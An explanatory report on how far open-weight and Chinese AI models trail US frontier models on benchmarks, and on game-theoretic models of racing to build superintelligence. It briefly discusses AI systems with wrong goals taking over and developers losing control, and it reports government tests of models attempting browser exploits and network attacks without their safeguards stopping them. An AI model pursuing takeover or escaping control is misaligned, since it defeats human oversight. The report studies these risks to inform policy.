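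In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi was trained with less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, a saving that large should have taken a year, but it took less than six months. Either Moonshot was unusually efficient or the benchmarks overstated its model's ability.

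Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A separate 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached first. The delay was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, either on purpose or because they fail to filter them out of their data. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

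CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same pattern in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results made it about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind. These are some of CAISI's results, in percent:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
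| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro did about as well on the mathematics and science tests as Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, but it was far behind on the last three. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high as V4 Pro's. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the outcome, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

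Other methods mostly give figures between these. Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For computer hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for two recent models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai.

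Analysts disagree about whether the lag is growing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was released, and has grown since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out within weeks of each other, but only R1 was a reasoning model, so a trend measured from V3 can easily point the opposite way from one measured from R1.

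The choice of tests also matters over longer periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge models from every period by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was made.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The dispute intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, said that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* contrasts his view with the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

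The analyst scaling01 estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. At the time, the Intelligence Index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, in which K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

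Government testers also found that K3 trailed the best models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

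The testers ran only a few of these tests, and they had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without special access might get more help from K3 than from a better US model that refuses. For this kind of danger, the public is protected for less time than the lag between the best models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its parameters on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with US models on a newer Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published the parameters. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not published anything better. Lags always grow between releases, so a release-day figure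 shows the follower at its best. On the same index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, about halfway between scaling01's two estimates.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Open-weight models and Chinese models therefore can't be treated as the same group of followers, although they overlap heavily.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April, in late December, about eight and a half months after its launch. Moonshot seems to have been faster. On the index that Raschka used, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, in October, six and a half months after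 Mythos Preview's launch. The result might be different on Epoch AI's index.

The lag between released models measures how quickly a follower can reproduce an ability that another developer has already demonstrated, sometimes with the help of that developer's own outputs. It does not measure who could build superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet, so there is no model to distil and no finished method to copy. Whoever builds it first will have to do the research and have enough compute for the experiments. A company four months behind on benchmarks might be years from doing that alone, or it might have the key idea that everyone else lacks.

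### Will the lag last?

These comparisons already miss part of the leaders' advantage. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Fable 5, the first public Claude model of similar ability, was released in June. Measuring the lag from Fable 5's release leaves out about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. US developers also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month. If leaders hold back more of their best models, the measured lag could shrink while the real lag grows.

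Automated research could widen the real lag further, because leaders can run more copies of better models to do their research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter much more within a few years. Davidson's estimate for Anthropic suggests it may matter already, and the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is weaker evidence of the same.

Suppose a leader that is four months ahead doubles its rate of progress while the follower keeps its old pace. After a year, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed eight months earlier, and the gap has grown from four to 16 months of progress at the old pace. Assuming that the follower doesn't speed up at all underestimates the follower while good models are publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that makes AI experiments run faster, so Moonshot can automate some of its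 research too.

Extrapolating past scores gives conflicting answers. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's index. Both projections use the same companies and differ mainly in their benchmarks.

The supply of compute is a better guide. Epoch AI suspects the lag has been fairly stable because the compute gap has been too, and in April 2026 it thought neither was likely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building huge new data centres, while export controls hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. In November EconoTimes reported that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from that month into 2027, and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year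 or more.

Chinese chip factories may eventually catch up, which would make export controls on foreign chips matter less. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to push harder for advanced AI. If China made enough chips to match American compute, its companies would no longer depend on distillation or copied methods to stay close, and their own research would have a real chance of putting them ahead.

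## Why would a competitor build now because a rival could build later?

A developer may believe that its system would be much safer if built in two years and still build it today, because it expects a rival to build one in the meantime. It would not need to build first if it could trust the rival to keep a promise to wait. For decades, political scientists have studied this inability to trust a rival's promises as a cause of war.

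### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly for both sides, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Rational states might still miss it because they hide how strong or determined they are. They might also face a commitment problem, in which a bargain that suits both sides fails because at least one would later have an incentive to break it and no higher authority could prevent that.

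Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because each side can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger can't punish the other once he is dead. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the losers would also be unable to punish the winner.

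Preventive war is a closer parallel to falling costs. Suppose a state is weak today but will be much stronger in a few years. It would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength if its neighbour left it alone now. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to concede. The neighbour can foresee this and may attack while it is still the stronger side. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

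German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He says this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that preventive and preemptive war both depend on a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive war the shift comes from something like faster economic growth, while in a preemptive war it comes from waiting, which gives the opponent the chance to strike first. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and both sides care enough about the long run, a rise of just over 11 percentage points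 in one side's chance of winning is enough.

The same reasoning applies to a rival that cannot yet afford to build advanced AI. It may sincerely promise never to do so, but once the cost has fallen far enough, breaking the promise could win it a decisive advantage, and a leader that had waited would have lost its head start. The faster costs fall, the more a leader gives up with each year it waits. In Fearon's and Powell's models, states respond to such a shift in power by attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states might do so over AI too, but a leader in AI can also respond by building first.

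Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often rules out peace by itself. Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. AI development is different because falling costs change the number of parties able to build from year to year.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose a developer can build superintelligence now or later. If it builds now, the system is safe with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a catastrophe. If it waits, more safety research raises that probability to 0.9, but a rival may build first, with a system that is safe with probability 0.7. Being first with a safe system is worth 1, being second behind a safe system is worth 0.2, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone.

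Building now is therefore worth 0.7. If *r* is the chance that a rival gets there first, waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 0.9 + r × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.9 − 0.76r.

Building now is better once this falls below 0.7, which happens when

r > (0.9 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26.

The numerator is the safety the developer gains by waiting, and the denominator is what it loses if it waits and a rival builds first.

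If *n* rivals are able to build, and each has an independent probability of 0.1 of building before the developer, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore r = 1 − 0.9^n.

| Able rivals | Chance that one gets there first | Value of waiting | Value of building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
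| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The developer should wait while only two rivals can afford to build, but it should build once a third can. This is true even though each of the three will probably hold back and none has become more aggressive.

The tipping point depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If second place were worth 0.8, building now would be the better choice only if *r* exceeded 0.59, which would take nine able rivals.

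Rivals can make the same calculation, so their chance of building is not fixed at 0.1. Suppose two equally capable parties each have an even chance of coming first if they build at the same time. The average value of first and second place is 0.6, so each can expect 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if both build now and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if both wait. But if only one waits, the one that builds now can expect 0.7 and the one that waits can expect 0.14.

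Each party therefore does better by building now, whatever the other does. It gets 0.7 instead of 0.54 if the other waits, and 0.42 instead of 0.14 if the other builds. A binding promise to wait would make both better off and cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, but without a way to enforce the promise, both build now.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

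### When one mistaken builder is enough

The formula for *r* also describes a problem that can arise without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents, any of whom could do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them care only about the common good, but each judges the value of the action independently and may get it wrong. If the action is harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

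1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1, this is the same as the chance that a rival builds first. In one of their examples, a single agent would make the mistake about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one of them acts is about half.

In the unilateralist's curse, the value of the action does not depend on who takes it, and nobody gains by being first. Someone acts because they have misjudged the consequences. The developer in the two-period example, by contrast, knows exactly how dangerous its system is and builds anyway to avoid coming second.

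They also call for opposite responses when more parties are able to act. In a race, more rivals make each party less cautious. But a thoughtful altruist who is alone in favouring an action should suspect that everyone else has seen something they missed, and should be more cautious when more agents could act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four.

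A competitor can act out of fear of a rival and also misjudge that rival. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

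As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good would hold back enough to cancel the bias towards action. The reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history does not clearly support the principle. The principle would also do little to slow a race, because a party seeking its own gain has no reason to follow it.

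### Cutting safety to stay ahead

A developer in a race can also save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

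A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. As more teams join, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous.

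Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column. More information does too, because teams can see when cutting safety could decide the race. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team needs to cut safety only enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

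Falling costs could raise the risk in two ways in this model. They bring in more teams, and if followers also catch up with the leader, the spread of capabilities μ shrinks and cutting safety does more to help a team win. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities, reducing μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 33% to 67%.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

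The results for the number of teams and for information have exceptions. When capability matters much more than safety and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than keeping it private.

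Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors take more safety risks when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both influenced how often the player chose unsafe development. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered. The experiment also made each player bear only their own risk, so it provides little evidence about how people behave when one player's failure would ruin everyone.

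### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the prospect of even a severe catastrophe need not make competitors slow down, because the loser of a race suffers the catastrophe too.

Tan's model has two states racing to deploy AGI with a total value of *V*. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost *I* and keeps a share 1 − *S* of the value. The follower gets the share *S*, which Tan assumes is close to zero. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are

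leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so this term cancels out when it compares the two. Leading is better once *V* exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose the investment costs 1, the follower gains nothing from AGI, the system is safe with probability 0.7, and each state loses 10 in a catastrophe. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than about 1.4, but the leader expects to gain from deploying it only if AGI is worth more than about 5.7. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 4, the leader expects to lose 1.2 and the follower expects to lose 3. Each state would therefore rather deploy the system itself, even though it expects to lose by doing so, than let the other state deploy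 it.

If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 instead of 10, a state still prefers to lead once AGI is worth 1.4, but deployment has a positive payoff only when AGI is worth more than 44. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the suicide region larger. A planner who cared about both states would count the loss twice and wait until AGI was worth 10 if the loss were 10, or 87 if it were 100.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. In the AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a competitor if its rival deploys anyway.

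The cancellation depends on that last condition. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally unsafe system, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys for a while. He defends this by arguing that the race is already under way. In the two-period example, a rival might never build, so the size of the catastrophe matters. If a catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0, building now is the better choice only when *r* exceeds 0.42, and if it is worth −10, *r* must exceed 0.80. The harm cancels completely only when a rival is certain to build first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing when two firms can see and respond to each other's progress.

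The probability of catastrophe also affects the threshold for leading in Tan's model. If the system is safe with probability 0.35 instead of 0.7, the threshold doubles, because the prize is less likely to materialise. Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, would not stop the race. In the model, a warning shot that only showed how much there was to lose would change nothing, but one that convinced both states that their systems were less safe than they had thought would delay them somewhat.

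A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, times the difference between the two safety probabilities. With the numbers above and a *D* of 10, if a state puts its own chance of safety at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.6, the premium is 1. That covers the whole investment, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. In this case, a worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to hurry. Both states may believe they are the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

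Tan calls this a version of the unilateralist's curse, though it only loosely resembles it. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas Tan's competitor acts to prevent harm because it thinks the danger depends on who deploys the AI.

### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to impose an extra cost on the leader alone, so that the cost no longer cancels out. A developer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying a system, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A penalty that applied only after a global catastrophe would not work, because nobody would be left to collect it.

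According to Tan, the leader behaves as the planner would if its liability is 2*D*, or 20 in the example. Depositing that much is impossible for a catastrophe that threatens everyone, as Tan acknowledges, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment, and the full amount might be feasible for lesser disasters. The calculation also does not quite match the proposal, because it assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposal, the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, and a guaranteed loss needs to be only 2(1 − π)*D*, or 6 in the example, to have the same effect.

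The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan cites an existing proposal for a "windfall clause", which would commit the winner to passing on part of its gains. The share that makes the leader wait as long as the planner would is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example this is 43%, and it rises to 49% if a catastrophe costs 100. With an equal split, a state never gains by leading, because it would pay for the investment and get no more than the follower. Tan recommends both remedies together, because a state that expects to lose everything by coming second may be willing to forfeit its deposit.

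Sharing the prize brings back Fearon's commitment problem. A promise to share is most valuable if AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage, but in that case nobody can make the winner hand over 43% of the proceeds.

In Tan's model of the race, monitoring helps at some stages and hurts at others. A leader can take its time if it sees that its rival is far from being able to deploy. But a follower that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, firms can keep adjusting their speed, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses its safety level only once.

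### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

Developers might race because they want to win or because they ignore the danger they impose on one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives in a model of three competing AI companies. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

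In the baseline, each company puts half its compute into making its AI more capable. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates of the real risk. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so at this speed an extra month for all three companies would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%. In the model, this would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, or 8.3%.

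If the three companies could choose one speed for all of them, they would accept an extra month of delay for any reduction in the total hazard above 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company deciding alone needs a much larger reduction. If it slows down by itself, the hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three did. It also loses 2.75%, made up of the same 0.25% from the delay and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. It would therefore accept the delay only if an extra month taken by all three would reduce the hazard by at least about 8.3%.

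Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the danger that companies impose on one another, and 7.5% for the contest. The 7.5% is what the other two motives leave unexplained, not a measurement, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would put half their compute into research. Impatience and disregard for others could not produce such a fast race by themselves, at least under the model's other assumptions.

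Removing one motive at a time shows how they work together:

| What drives the companies | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the danger imposed on others | 50% | 75% |
| Only the danger imposed on others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Only the contest | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (one speed for all) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of avoidable risk, or 91%. If the companies already take full account of the danger they create, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the original 69 points. The average of the two figures is 65%. When Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the corresponding figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. On average, then, the contest accounts for most of the avoidable risk only if the danger is very high. If the danger is lower, the failure to count other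 companies' losses matters slightly more.

Adding competitors has much the same effect as adding able rivals in the two-period example. When there are two companies, they put 11% of their compute into capability research. This rises to 50% with three companies and 95% with four, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that when all companies move at the same speed, the total danger at that speed is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

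One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06% that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect because the companies respond by speeding up their capability research. When Gan has every company use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to 54%.

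The companies in the model choose a constant research share at the start and cannot respond if a rival pulls ahead. The baseline also requires the whole period to last at least about 13 months and the chance of catastrophe at full speed to be at least about 12%. Otherwise, no contest, however strong, would make companies settle on putting half their compute into research.

Contrary to the usual worry about the spread of AI methods, Gan finds that companies would slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research created, so they would move at the pace a common rule would set. In practice, they would publish late and keep some work private, which would bring back some of the competition. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model excludes, could also read what they published.

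## When is it better to wait even though rivals will be able to build?

### How bad is it to come second?

In the two-period example, the developer should build at once if the chance that a rival gets there first is above about 0.26. This assumes that second place is worth only 0.2, when first place is worth 1. If second place is worth *v*, the tipping point becomes

r = 0.2 / (0.9 − 0.7v).

The last column of the table assumes, as before, that each able rival has a 0.1 chance of building first.

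| Value of second place | Build now if the chance of being beaten exceeds | Able rivals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 9 |
| 1 | never | – |

The best choice for two equal parties also changes once second place is worth more than about 0.56. If second place is worth 0.2, each party does better by building now, whatever the other does. If it is worth 0.8, each party can expect 0.81 if both wait, but 0.70 if it builds alone. If its rival builds, it can expect 0.63 by building too and 0.56 by waiting. Each party therefore does best by matching its rival, and a party unsure what its rival will do does better by waiting if the chance that the rival waits is above 39%.

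Latecomers to most technologies have done well. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three technologies. He treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. By contrast, when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies just had slightly worse planes. Alexander expects AI to be more like stealth bombers, with a country two years behind having somewhat worse AI.

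Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, agree that there is no finish line, but conclude from this that the United States must always stay ahead. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which neither side could gain an irreversible edge and Germany feared attack whenever its fleet was weaker. They argue that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap in economic output could grow exponentially, and that the side that produces more wins long wars. Even a brief period of parity might be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who thought it would not last might attack Taiwan while they could.

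The history Prasad and Welch cite supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They write that Germany and Japan had better weapons and tactics early in the Second World War but lost to countries with far more industry. This supports using AI widely and keeping roughly level with China, but it hardly justifies releasing an unsafe system in order to be first. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if "existential safety concerns" about AI become overwhelming.

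Second place would be much worse if the winner gained a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough to gain one. A state might need AI fifteen generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centre. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture.

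They concede that an intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead. Alexander agrees that this would be a real race, but he thinks the winner would almost certainly lose control, because the AI would pass through many levels of ability before anyone could correct its faults. He argues that people who call AI an ordinary technology have no reason to worry about winning, and that people who expect a sudden leap should worry most about control. But someone could consistently want to race if they expected progress to be fast enough to give the leader a lasting advantage and slow enough for the leader to test each new system.

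### When winning is itself the disaster

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the premises of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner. These premises are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their survival.

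The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to make its deterrent useless has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, none of them promising. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there is no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might believe it can still win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security against spies would make it harder for a rival to keep up by stealing the research, but would also give it more reason to attack.

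If the project survives, its owner still has to control a system that can overpower the armed forces of great powers. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely failure to control it is, but they point out that one state could gain such a lead only through very rapid progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeyed would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country, so a government that raced to protect democracy from a foreign autocracy could end up destroying it at home.

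They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", also known as a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is better as long as the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

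Most of this tolerance comes from the large gap between 10 and 2. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security rather than dominance, and a government that wanted to dominate others would put a higher value on winning alone. They also describe a case in which a state concerned only with its survival would build. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. It regards losing control and China building a system as equally bad. The example treats the 20% as fixed and leaves out the risk of war.

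*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) calculates how high the risk must be for a state to prefer that nobody builds. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, *W* the gain from winning safely and *D* the loss in a catastrophe. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building alone is worth

(1 − q)W − qD,

which is negative once *q* exceeds W / (W + D). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

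The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe was well above 50%. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view making an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a state that held back could not retaliate after its rival succeeded. The post's reply is that the threshold does not depend on the harm from losing the race.

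But the harm of losing to a safe rival does affect how far a state must trust that rival. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and the chance of losing control is 20%. If losing to a safe rival is worth −1, a state should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If losing is worth −3, the threshold rises to 62%. So Ash has a point even when both states would prefer that nobody built.

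Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game by adjusting the payoffs that advocates of racing have in mind. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| Assumption added | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes catastrophe likelier | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
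| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They list five dangers for the second row: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a cascading breakdown of society, and a gradual loss of human power to AI systems that do as they are told. Technical work on AI's goals addresses only the first. Much safety research consists of tests, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a system fails. And if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

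In the third row, racing is still at least as good as waiting, whatever the rival does. The last row is the only one where waiting becomes the better reply to a rival that waits, and it assumes that cooperation works and is worth a lot, which is much of what opponents of waiting deny. On the other hand, the second row leaves the payoff from racing alone at 4, even though a lone racer would face several of the same dangers. Lowering it below 3 would have made the case for waiting without assuming any benefit from cooperation.

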